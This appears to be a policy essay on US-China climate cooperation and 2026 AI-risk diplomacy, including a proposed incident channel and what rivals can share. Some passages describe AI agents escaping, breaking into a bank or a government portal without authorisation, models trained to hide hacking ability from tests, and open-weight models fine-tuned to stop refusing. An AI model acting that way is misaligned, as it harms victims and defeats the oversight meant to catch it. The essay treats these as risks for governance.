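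American elections have done more lasting damage to climate cooperation than disputes over Taiwan. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in both of his terms, and neither withdrawal was a response to Chinese conduct on climate or AI. Wang and Bland report that Chinese negotiators cited the first withdrawal when Kerry visited in 2021 and 2023. Keeping climate separate from other issues can protect cooperation from a dispute over chips, but not from an American president who doesn't want to cooperate on climate.

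### The science agreement of 2024

The two countries had also cooperated under a science and technology agreement since 1979. They usually renewed it every five years, but in August 2023 they extended it by only six months, and then by another six. Some members of Congress wanted to end it. VOA reports that they objected to joint agricultural projects that included analysing drone images for irrigation, because the methods might have military uses.

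The US and China signed a narrower version of their science and technology agreement on 13 December 2024. It covers only basic research (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*) and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing (Associated Press, *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*). The South China Morning Post reported that the new version has stronger rules on researcher safety and two-way data sharing, and that more American agencies now review each project.

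The agreement compartmentalises cooperation by subject. Scientists can still study the atmosphere together, but the agreement would probably exclude a joint project to forecast solar power with a new AI model. It may also exclude work on new batteries, depending on what officials count as a critical technology. It therefore gives more protection to cooperation on climate science than to cooperation on the technology to stop climate change.

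Supporters think the United States now has more to gain from the agreement than it used to. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement probably helped China more in the past, but that American scientists can now learn from China in several fields. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, reports that the number of papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers has fallen by about 20% in recent years. It warns that cutting ties makes it harder for Americans to see what China is discovering. Critics can answer that Chinese scientists learn from these contacts too, and that governments can't always tell which basic research will have military uses.

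### What remains in late 2026

Official climate cooperation between Washington and Beijing has largely stopped. Besides leaving the Paris Agreement, the Trump administration has withdrawn from the underlying United Nations climate convention, according to Davis Vanguard's *Newsom Signs MOU with UK for Sustainable Development and Clean Tech* (2026). In November 2026, for the second year in a row, it sent no official delegation to the annual UN climate conference, COP31 in Turkey. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying the United States was focused on "common sense, not climate nonsense".

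The science agreement remains in place and runs for five years from August 2024, according to *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine. The two governments have also begun talking about AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China sees these talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it once saw climate talks. This nearly reverses the original proposal, which treated climate as the safe subject and AI as the dangerous one.

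American states and cities have kept some contacts going. Reuters reported that America Is All In, a coalition of mostly Democratic politicians and officials, brought around 120 delegates to COP31. State and city leaders there, who represent more than 60% of the US economy, promised to continue their climate work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blasts Trump’s climate retreat as giving China an edge* (2026).

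California has the most direct ties with China. EIN Presswire's *Governor Newsom inks new global partnerships at COP30* lists five climate agreements it signed in 2023, with a national planning agency, the provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu, and the cities of Beijing and Shanghai. California made similar deals in 2017 in response to Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Those deals were non-binding and set no new emissions targets, according to VOA's *California Governor Brown Says US Will Stay in Climate Fight*. A state can exchange advice on power grids or building rules, but it can't change tariffs or export controls.

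Contacts between US states and China may be most useful for maintaining relationships until Washington returns to climate cooperation. Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* counts California Governor Gavin Newsom's October 2023 trip to China among the steps that led to the statement. Li Gao, the head of China's delegation at the 2025 climate conference, told AFP that he believed the United States would come back (*China Says US Will "Some Day" Return To Climate Fold*).

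Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, but Trump remains president for two more years. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona admitted at COP31 that her party had told other countries the first Trump term was an aberration, and "then Donald Trump was elected a second time". China has good reason to count less on future American cooperation than it did in 2015.

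Companies can still trade equipment, license technology or build factories together. Third Way's *Securing US Clean Energy* examines the risks of such partnerships with China, including stolen intellectual property, supply disruption, leaked data and military use. Trade can spread clean technology without a climate agreement, but governments can block that trade on security grounds.

### Who would learn from whom

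When the Clean Energy Research Center opened, Americans mainly worried about what China would learn from them. China now leads in producing, using and exporting solar panels, batteries, wind turbines and electric vehicles, according to WGCU's *China and the U.S. are the world's biggest polluters* (2026). Two-thirds of the passenger vehicles sold in China are electric. At COP31 Newsom said "China is cleaning our clock" and that he worried whether American carmakers would survive another decade.

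As a result, American fears now include dependence on Chinese technology as well as the loss of American technology to China. In 2014 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, raised concerns about intellectual property in joint clean energy research. Its *2025 Executive Summary* lists chapters on "Beijing's Weaponization of Supply Chains" and on China's push to dominate global energy.

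In a new joint center, Chinese companies would have more secrets to protect in solar panels and batteries. They would probably do as American companies did and share test data but not their best manufacturing methods. GAO noted that American companies had complained that China made them hand over technology in return for access to its market. Washington could now ask Chinese battery makers to license their methods to factories in the United States, and the battery makers would have the same reasons to refuse. China might want American software or research in return, and the two governments would then have to decide whether to include AI.

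China's progress also raises doubts about how much climate cooperation matters. WGCU reports that Chinese emissions have been flat or falling for two and a half years, and fell 3% in the latest quarter, the largest drop since the COVID-19 pandemic. Nearly two years of that period came after Trump returned to office. Alex Wang, a law professor at UCLA, credits much of this progress to about twenty years of consistent Chinese planning. American emissions, by contrast, rose in 2025.

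Some writers conclude that rivalry can do more for the climate than cooperation. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Why US-China Rivalry Can Actually Help Fight Climate Change* argues that American carmakers can win government support for electric vehicles by pointing to a world market that China might otherwise capture. A column in The Hill urged the United States to contest China's lead in clean energy instead of emphasising cooperation. Both arguments depend on the US government wanting to win this competition, but the Trump administration has cut support for solar power, batteries and electric vehicles.

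If clean energy is profitable in itself, countries do not need threats to sustain cooperation on climate. Suppose the payoff from cheating on a cooperating partner falls from 5 to 2.5 because coal is no longer cheaper than solar power. Cheating then yields less than the 3 from cooperating. Withdrawing climate cooperation also becomes a poor way to punish cheating on AI. China would be unlikely to close its solar farms to protest against chip controls, because it would hurt itself. It could suspend climate talks, as it did in 2022, but emissions would barely change.

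Cooperation is still useful where clean technology doesn't pay for itself, as in capturing carbon from cement works or stopping leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. It could also keep trade disputes from making solar panels and batteries more expensive everywhere.

### Where climate technology and AI meet

It is hard to cooperate on climate technology without affecting AI. The clearest connection is electricity, which data centres need in large amounts. In May 2026 Trump told Fox News that he had allowed AI companies to build their own power plants because the grid could never have supplied enough electricity. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, so cheaper solar panels and batteries would probably help American AI more than Chinese AI.

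This is a good argument for buying Chinese batteries even if one mainly wants the United States to win the AI race. The main objection is that a hostile government could use connected equipment to interfere with a data centre or power grid. Buyers could reduce this risk by using Chinese battery cells with control software from a company they trust. Joint research could focus on less sensitive matters, such as how to connect new power plants quickly. California already works with Denmark on cleaner power for data centres and faster grid connections.

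AI can also help the climate directly. A model that predicts wind, sunshine and demand lets grid operators keep fewer gas plants on standby, and one that predicts the properties of chemicals can help researchers find new battery materials to test. American and Chinese researchers could compare their models' predictions, or publish shared test data, without exchanging the models. This would resemble the successful battery testing at the Clean Energy Research Center.

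Sharing the models themselves would be riskier. A detailed model of a power grid could show an attacker which lines to disable, and software that finds battery materials might also find materials for weapons. The December 2024 agreement avoids these dangers by excluding AI, but it also rules out some fairly harmless work, such as improving a shared forecast of cloud cover. Officials could instead judge each project by its data and likely uses, although this would take longer and they would sometimes be wrong.

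The drone project that worried members of Congress shows how hard such judgments can be. Software that finds dry patches in a field could help farmers save water, but similar methods might help an army find vehicles. Cooperation makes more sense if the method is already public, since a Chinese partner would gain little it couldn't get from a journal. The objections are stronger if the project includes unpublished software, detailed images of sensitive places or training in military applications.

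Buying Chinese equipment also creates dependence, but losing a supplier of solar panels does harm more slowly than losing a supplier of fuel. Power plants can run out of gas within weeks if deliveries stop, while the solar panels already on American roofs would keep working if China stopped selling new ones. The United States would have trouble building new solar farms, but it would have time to find other suppliers. Still, a country that relies on cheap imports may never develop an industry of its own, and China has shown that it will suspend cooperation in a political dispute. Stockpiles and a few domestic factories would reduce the danger while keeping most of the savings.

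The hardest moral problem is forced labour in Xinjiang, where police have used mass surveillance against Uyghurs. In 2021 Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told members of Congress that climate talks had so far avoided reports that Uyghurs were being forced to make solar panels. Pershing said "we can separate out" climate and human rights abuses, according to CNN (2021). China has repeatedly denied the reports.

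Pershing's approach had a practical justification, since raising forced labour might have ended the talks without freeing anyone. But if the reports are true, American buyers who ignore them are helping to fund the abuse, and honest manufacturers have to compete with companies that don't pay for labour. Supporters of cooperation can't treat forced labour as a separate issue when the solar panels are the reason for cooperating.

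Import rules can address forced labour while governments negotiate separately on climate issues such as methane. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, an American law that took effect in June 2022, blocks goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can show they were made without forced labour. The law makes some solar panels more expensive, and companies may respond by sending products made without forced labour to the United States and selling the others elsewhere. To prevent this, other large buyers would need similar rules, and inspectors would have to be able to trace materials back to factories that China doesn't let them visit freely.

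## US-China talks on AI risk

While climate diplomacy has faded, the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk more about AI. In 2026 their presidents discussed it at three summits, and they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Most of these agreements are only a sentence or two long, and the American and Chinese versions don't always match.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

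Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. Their officials met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with about nine people on each side, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). The delegations were poorly matched. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American one, while Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

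The two sides also wanted to discuss different things. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, gave a long presentation on how to evaluate and monitor AI. The Americans also complained that China was misusing AI in ways that threatened human rights. The Chinese officials complained about export controls and American limits on investment. Beijing said afterwards that its officials had objected to "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and wanted to keep communicating (ABC News, *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others*).

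On the same day, the United States announced that it would quadruple its tariff on Chinese electric vehicles. Jennifer Welch, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, thought China's decision to attend anyway showed that it had its own worries about AI. But the talks produced no agreement, and nobody scheduled another round. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

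In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. They have not both done so for every later promise about AI. The nuclear promise was easy to make because neither government wants software to start a nuclear war. It still allows software to advise the person who decides, and neither country can inspect the other's command system.

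### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs pointed out that the White House had not formally announced this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two accounts and concluded that Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine, the "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

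The first talks took place in the United States in September, just before Xi's state visit. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News. Both men also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treats the AI talks as part of the trade consultations. The two men have much more authority than the officials in Geneva had, but because they also bargain over tariffs and soybeans, it is harder to keep AI separate from the other disputes.

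The summit's outcome on AI is three sentences long. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

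The American fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes. American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, a narrower but still vague category. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

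China had long argued for broader cooperation, including ethical rules and a role for many countries. On 28 September a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the new dialogue meant that Beijing was adopting the narrower American approach (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026). The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He said China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

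### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more generally at the same dinner about cooperating in trade, science and technology and about managing differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

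Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

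The evidence for the military agreement is therefore mainly Bessent's word. He attended the meeting, and Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", so the presidents probably discussed the subject. But an oral account from one side can leave out conditions or make a shared opinion sound like a commitment.

Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. Frudd (2026) quotes him in *Bessent* as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone's choice of target is a military decision, but it may not be a major action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Even confirming every strike might involve little human judgment, since an officer who approves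 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Both have reasons to want a loose definition. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will rely on whatever the machine recommends.

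The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. The two governments may not regard a postponement as a breach, because the same newspaper reported that they had agreed only to meet in the last quarter of the year. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works yet. In November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December (Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*).

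### How an incident channel would work

The main argument for a channel is that one country might mistake an accident for an attack. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that this could happen when an AI system malfunctions. The two armed forces already have ways to discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, though a ship's country is usually easier to identify than an AI agent's. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on maritime safety met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

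Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank in Chicago and starts moving money between accounts. It uses a Chinese open-weight model and takes instructions from a server rented from a Chinese cloud company. Chinese intelligence could be responsible, but so could criminals in any country who downloaded the model, a Chinese company whose test agent escaped, or an American researcher whose experiment went wrong.

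The bank's software would probably detect the attack first, by flagging unusual transfers. American banks have up to 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident, so the government might not hear about the attack until Sunday. Investigators would then study the bank's logs, which might show what the agent did and which server it contacted. The agent's style of programming might suggest which model it used.

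However, identifying the model doesn't identify the person using it. Officials who are already suspicious can easily forget this. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. But American AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers too. According to ChinaTechNews, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June.

Next, American officials would have to decide whether the attack counts as an incident. If the threshold is too low, reports of ordinary bank fraud will fill the channel, and the people receiving them will stop treating messages as urgent. If it is too high, the first message may arrive after markets have opened and the bank's customers have panicked.

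In a useful message, the United States would give China the time of the attack, the kind of target, the server's address and a digital fingerprint of the agent's files (a short code that lets someone recognise an identical file without seeing its contents). It would ask whether China recognised the agent and could shut the server down, and make clear that it was not yet accusing anyone. It would leave out the bank's name, the security flaw and any secret method investigators used to trace the server.

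Officials in Beijing could ask the cloud company who rented the server and ask Chinese developers whether they had files with that fingerprint. They could not verify the Americans' account of the attack or rule out that someone had rented a Chinese server to frame China. If they suspected that Washington was using the request to gather information on Chinese cloud companies, they might refuse to investigate.

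A denial would be worth very little, because the Chinese government would deny the attack whether or not it was responsible. An action would tell the Americans more. Suppose they start with a 30% suspicion that the Chinese government is behind the attack. They think an innocent government would shut the server down within six hours 80% of the time, and a guilty one 20% of the time. If the server goes down, the chance that the government is guilty is

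(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%.

If the server stays up, the chance that the government is guilty is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. There is a 37% chance that it is innocent but slow, perhaps because the official who can order the shutdown is asleep. So the channel could make a crisis worse if the Americans expected a quick reply and the Chinese had nobody on duty. A guilty government could also learn to shut servers down quickly to look innocent.

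A crisis channel can fail simply because nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Chinese leaders may have wanted time to agree on a position, or they may have refused the call as punishment. A channel for AI incidents would be useless in a crisis if either government treated answering as a favour. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, which at least showed that the equipment worked and that someone was there.

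A government may also stay silent about an accident that its own companies caused. If the agent had escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a bank in Shanghai, a warning would have helped the Chinese stop it but embarrassed the company and exposed it to lawsuits. The two governments could make such warnings easier to give by agreeing that an early warning is not an admission of guilt. They would also have to decide what to do about servers in other countries, which neither government can shut down.

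### What rivals can safely share

An incident notice reveals relatively little, but other kinds of cooperation could help a rival build better AI or attack a system. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether each kind of joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

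The answer depends on what exactly the two sides exchange:

| Topic | Fairly safe to share | Risky to share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Time, type of target, file fingerprints | How investigators traced the attacker |
| Test methods | How to design and score a test | The secret questions, and ways to get the most out of a model |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Categories to block, error rates | Dangerous questions with correct answers |
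| Model security | General rules for access and record-keeping | The layout and weaknesses of a company's defences |
| Verification | Designs for monitoring equipment | Access to real data centres |

Bessent most wants to exchange test methods. If the United States gave Chinese developers the questions it uses to measure hacking ability, they could train their models to hide that ability. The two sides could instead explain how they write and score their questions, then each test the same open-weight Chinese model. Its weights are already public, so the comparison would reveal little about either side's best models. If one government found a dangerous ability that the other missed, both would learn something about their tests.

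In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could compare such rules without exchanging technology, although each would have to trust the other to enforce them.

Safeguards against biological misuse have a clearer shared benefit. A terrorist who wants help making a pathogen can use whichever country's model is less protected, so Americans gain from good Chinese safeguards and vice versa. But developers need dangerous questions, and sometimes expert answers, to test a safeguard. The two sides could keep the questions secret and compare how often their filters stop harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones.

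A safeguard that works in a company's own service may not last if the model's weights are open, because people who download the model can train it to stop refusing, as they did with DeepSeek's political censorship. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data might work better, since the model would then have less to reveal. American and Chinese researchers could compare ways of doing this, but a detailed list of what to remove would itself be a guide to dangerous research.

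Model security is the least promising subject for detailed cooperation. The US government accuses Chinese companies of stealing American technology, so it is unlikely to explain to them how American companies protect their model weights. Both countries want to keep unreleased models away from criminals, so they might agree on basic rules, such as limiting who can copy the weights and recording each copy. Most American companies would probably adopt such rules even without an agreement with China.

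Verification means checking whether the other side keeps a promise. Researchers from both countries could, for example, design a device that records how much computing a group of chips does, and test it in a small data centre built for the purpose. Both sides would need to examine the design, because neither would trust a device that only the other understood. Using the device would reveal much more than designing it, because inspectors would learn where a country's chips are and how many it has.

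Cooperation on verification could therefore begin before either government is ready for inspections. The two governments would also learn which promises can be checked. A limit on computing can at least be measured, but a promise to involve people in military decisions would be much harder to check, because an inspector could watch an officer press a button without knowing whether the officer had thought about the decision.

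### Unofficial talks

In Track 2 dialogues, scholars, former officials and companies can explore these subjects before governments commit to anything. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that by September 2026 think tanks and universities were running an informal network of these dialogues on AI. The Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have discussed AI and national security since 2019. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

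The Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She prefers narrow work on shared risks, such as exchanges on safety tests, agreed definitions, incident communication and scenario exercises. The Lakeside case could serve as such an exercise. The two sides could work through it separately, then compare when each would have sent a message and what it would have included. This might reveal, without a real crisis, that the two governments expected very different response times.

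Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong in December were open to working with the United States on safety but opposed a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said regulators should focus on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. It is encouraging that rival countries share lessons from plane crashes, but they may be less willing to share AI incidents, which may be easier to hide than crashes and more likely to reveal military secrets.

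Participants in unofficial talks can't commit their governments and may not know about secret programmes. Some advise officials, which makes their ideas more useful but leaves them less free to disagree with their government. It is very hard to tell how much these meetings influence policy. The subjects in Bessent's speech resemble those that scholars had proposed, but his staff could easily have thought of testing and a hotline themselves.

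### What each side means by AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese rules on AI safety also cover political stability. A chatbot that helped a user plan a peaceful protest could fail a Chinese safety test. If American officials agreed to reduce "AI safety risks" without defining the term, China might count the chatbot's help as one of those risks.

The difference between Chinese and American definitions of safety matters very little for a bank robbery, an escaped agent or a recipe for a virus, which both governments would call dangerous. Many American researchers also have concerns similar to Gao's about systems that change their own goals. The two countries can exchange methods for testing AI systems' hacking ability without taking up the political questions. The September texts make this possible because they refer only to "risks and benefits"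 and don't endorse either country's definition of safety.

The difference matters more for an incident channel. China might want to use it to report that an American chatbot was spreading false stories about its leaders, or helping people organise. The United States could not act on such a report without interfering with free speech. The governments could avoid this by limiting the channel to a list of incidents, such as attacks on banks, power grids and hospitals, and leaving out anything that consists only of speech. But Beijing might resist a list that omitted what it considers a serious danger.

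Washington also includes politics in its tests, as CAISI's scores for Communist Party narratives showed. A joint test of "misleading political content" would probably fail at once because the two governments disagree about which content is misleading.

A narrow definition of AI safety leaves out the people whom AI surveillance harms. The Australian researchers who study China's use of AI want the term to include safety from authoritarian abuse. In Geneva, the American delegation raised misuse and human rights. If Washington drops these issues, China may be more willing to discuss technical dangers, but Chinese officials can also present the talks as approval of their approach to AI. Governments could raise repression separately, as they do with forced labour, and use the incident channel only for incidents.

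### China's global proposals

Beijing presents its talks with Washington as part of a larger system centred on the United Nations. It also sponsors the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, and she criticised "closed and exclusive" groups, according to China News Service (2026). Stan reported that the Trump administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

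Other countries have reason to worry about a system that the two powers design alone. Stephen Jackson, the UN's resident coordinator in China, warned that AI could leave the UN's other 191 members behind. Between 2022 and June 2026, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity went to the United States and 10% to China, according to figures from Epoch AI in Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). This concentration is also a reason to start with these two countries, since they can do more about the most capable models than a meeting of 193 governments. But incidents will often involve servers or victims elsewhere, so other countries would eventually need a way to send and receive alerts.

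### Whether talks help China more than safety

Sceptics suspect that China uses these talks to delay American policies or to win concessions on chips. China certainly wants both, and its delegation raised export controls in Geneva. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral" of new controls. A president who has praised his friendship with Xi might hesitate to approve a new control just before a summit. The talks could also let either government claim to be dealing with AI's dangers while avoiding passing laws at home.

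So far, the talks have not prevented new controls. Washington restricted China's access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the limits would stay. He also said the United States "must stay ahead", so he doesn't seem to regard talks as a substitute for competition. The restriction and Bessent's statements are better evidence against the sceptics than either government's promises. But Trump has changed his mind about chip sales before, and Chinese negotiators may be hoping for rewards later.

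Another worry is that Chinese officials will use the talks to gather intelligence. A presentation on how Americans test models would show them which dangers the Americans take seriously and perhaps which they have overlooked. American officials have similar motives. Bloomberg reported that one of their aims in Geneva was to understand Chinese officials' plans better. Some of this information is useful to both sides, because a government that knows how its rival handles accidents is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The best protection is to decide in advance what each delegation may disclose, and to exclude secret test questions and details of companies' defences from the talks.

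Some Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. American sceptics think China wants talks because it is behind. Both could be partly right, since a country unsure of its position has good reason to want information about its rival.

The November round tests the sceptics' argument. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington announced the new chip rule, and in 2022 China suspended climate talks with the US because of a dispute over Taiwan. If Chinese officials attended the AI dialogue as planned, eleven days after the announcement, they probably want something from it besides chips. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if China postponed the dialogue and asked for looser controls in return for a new date.
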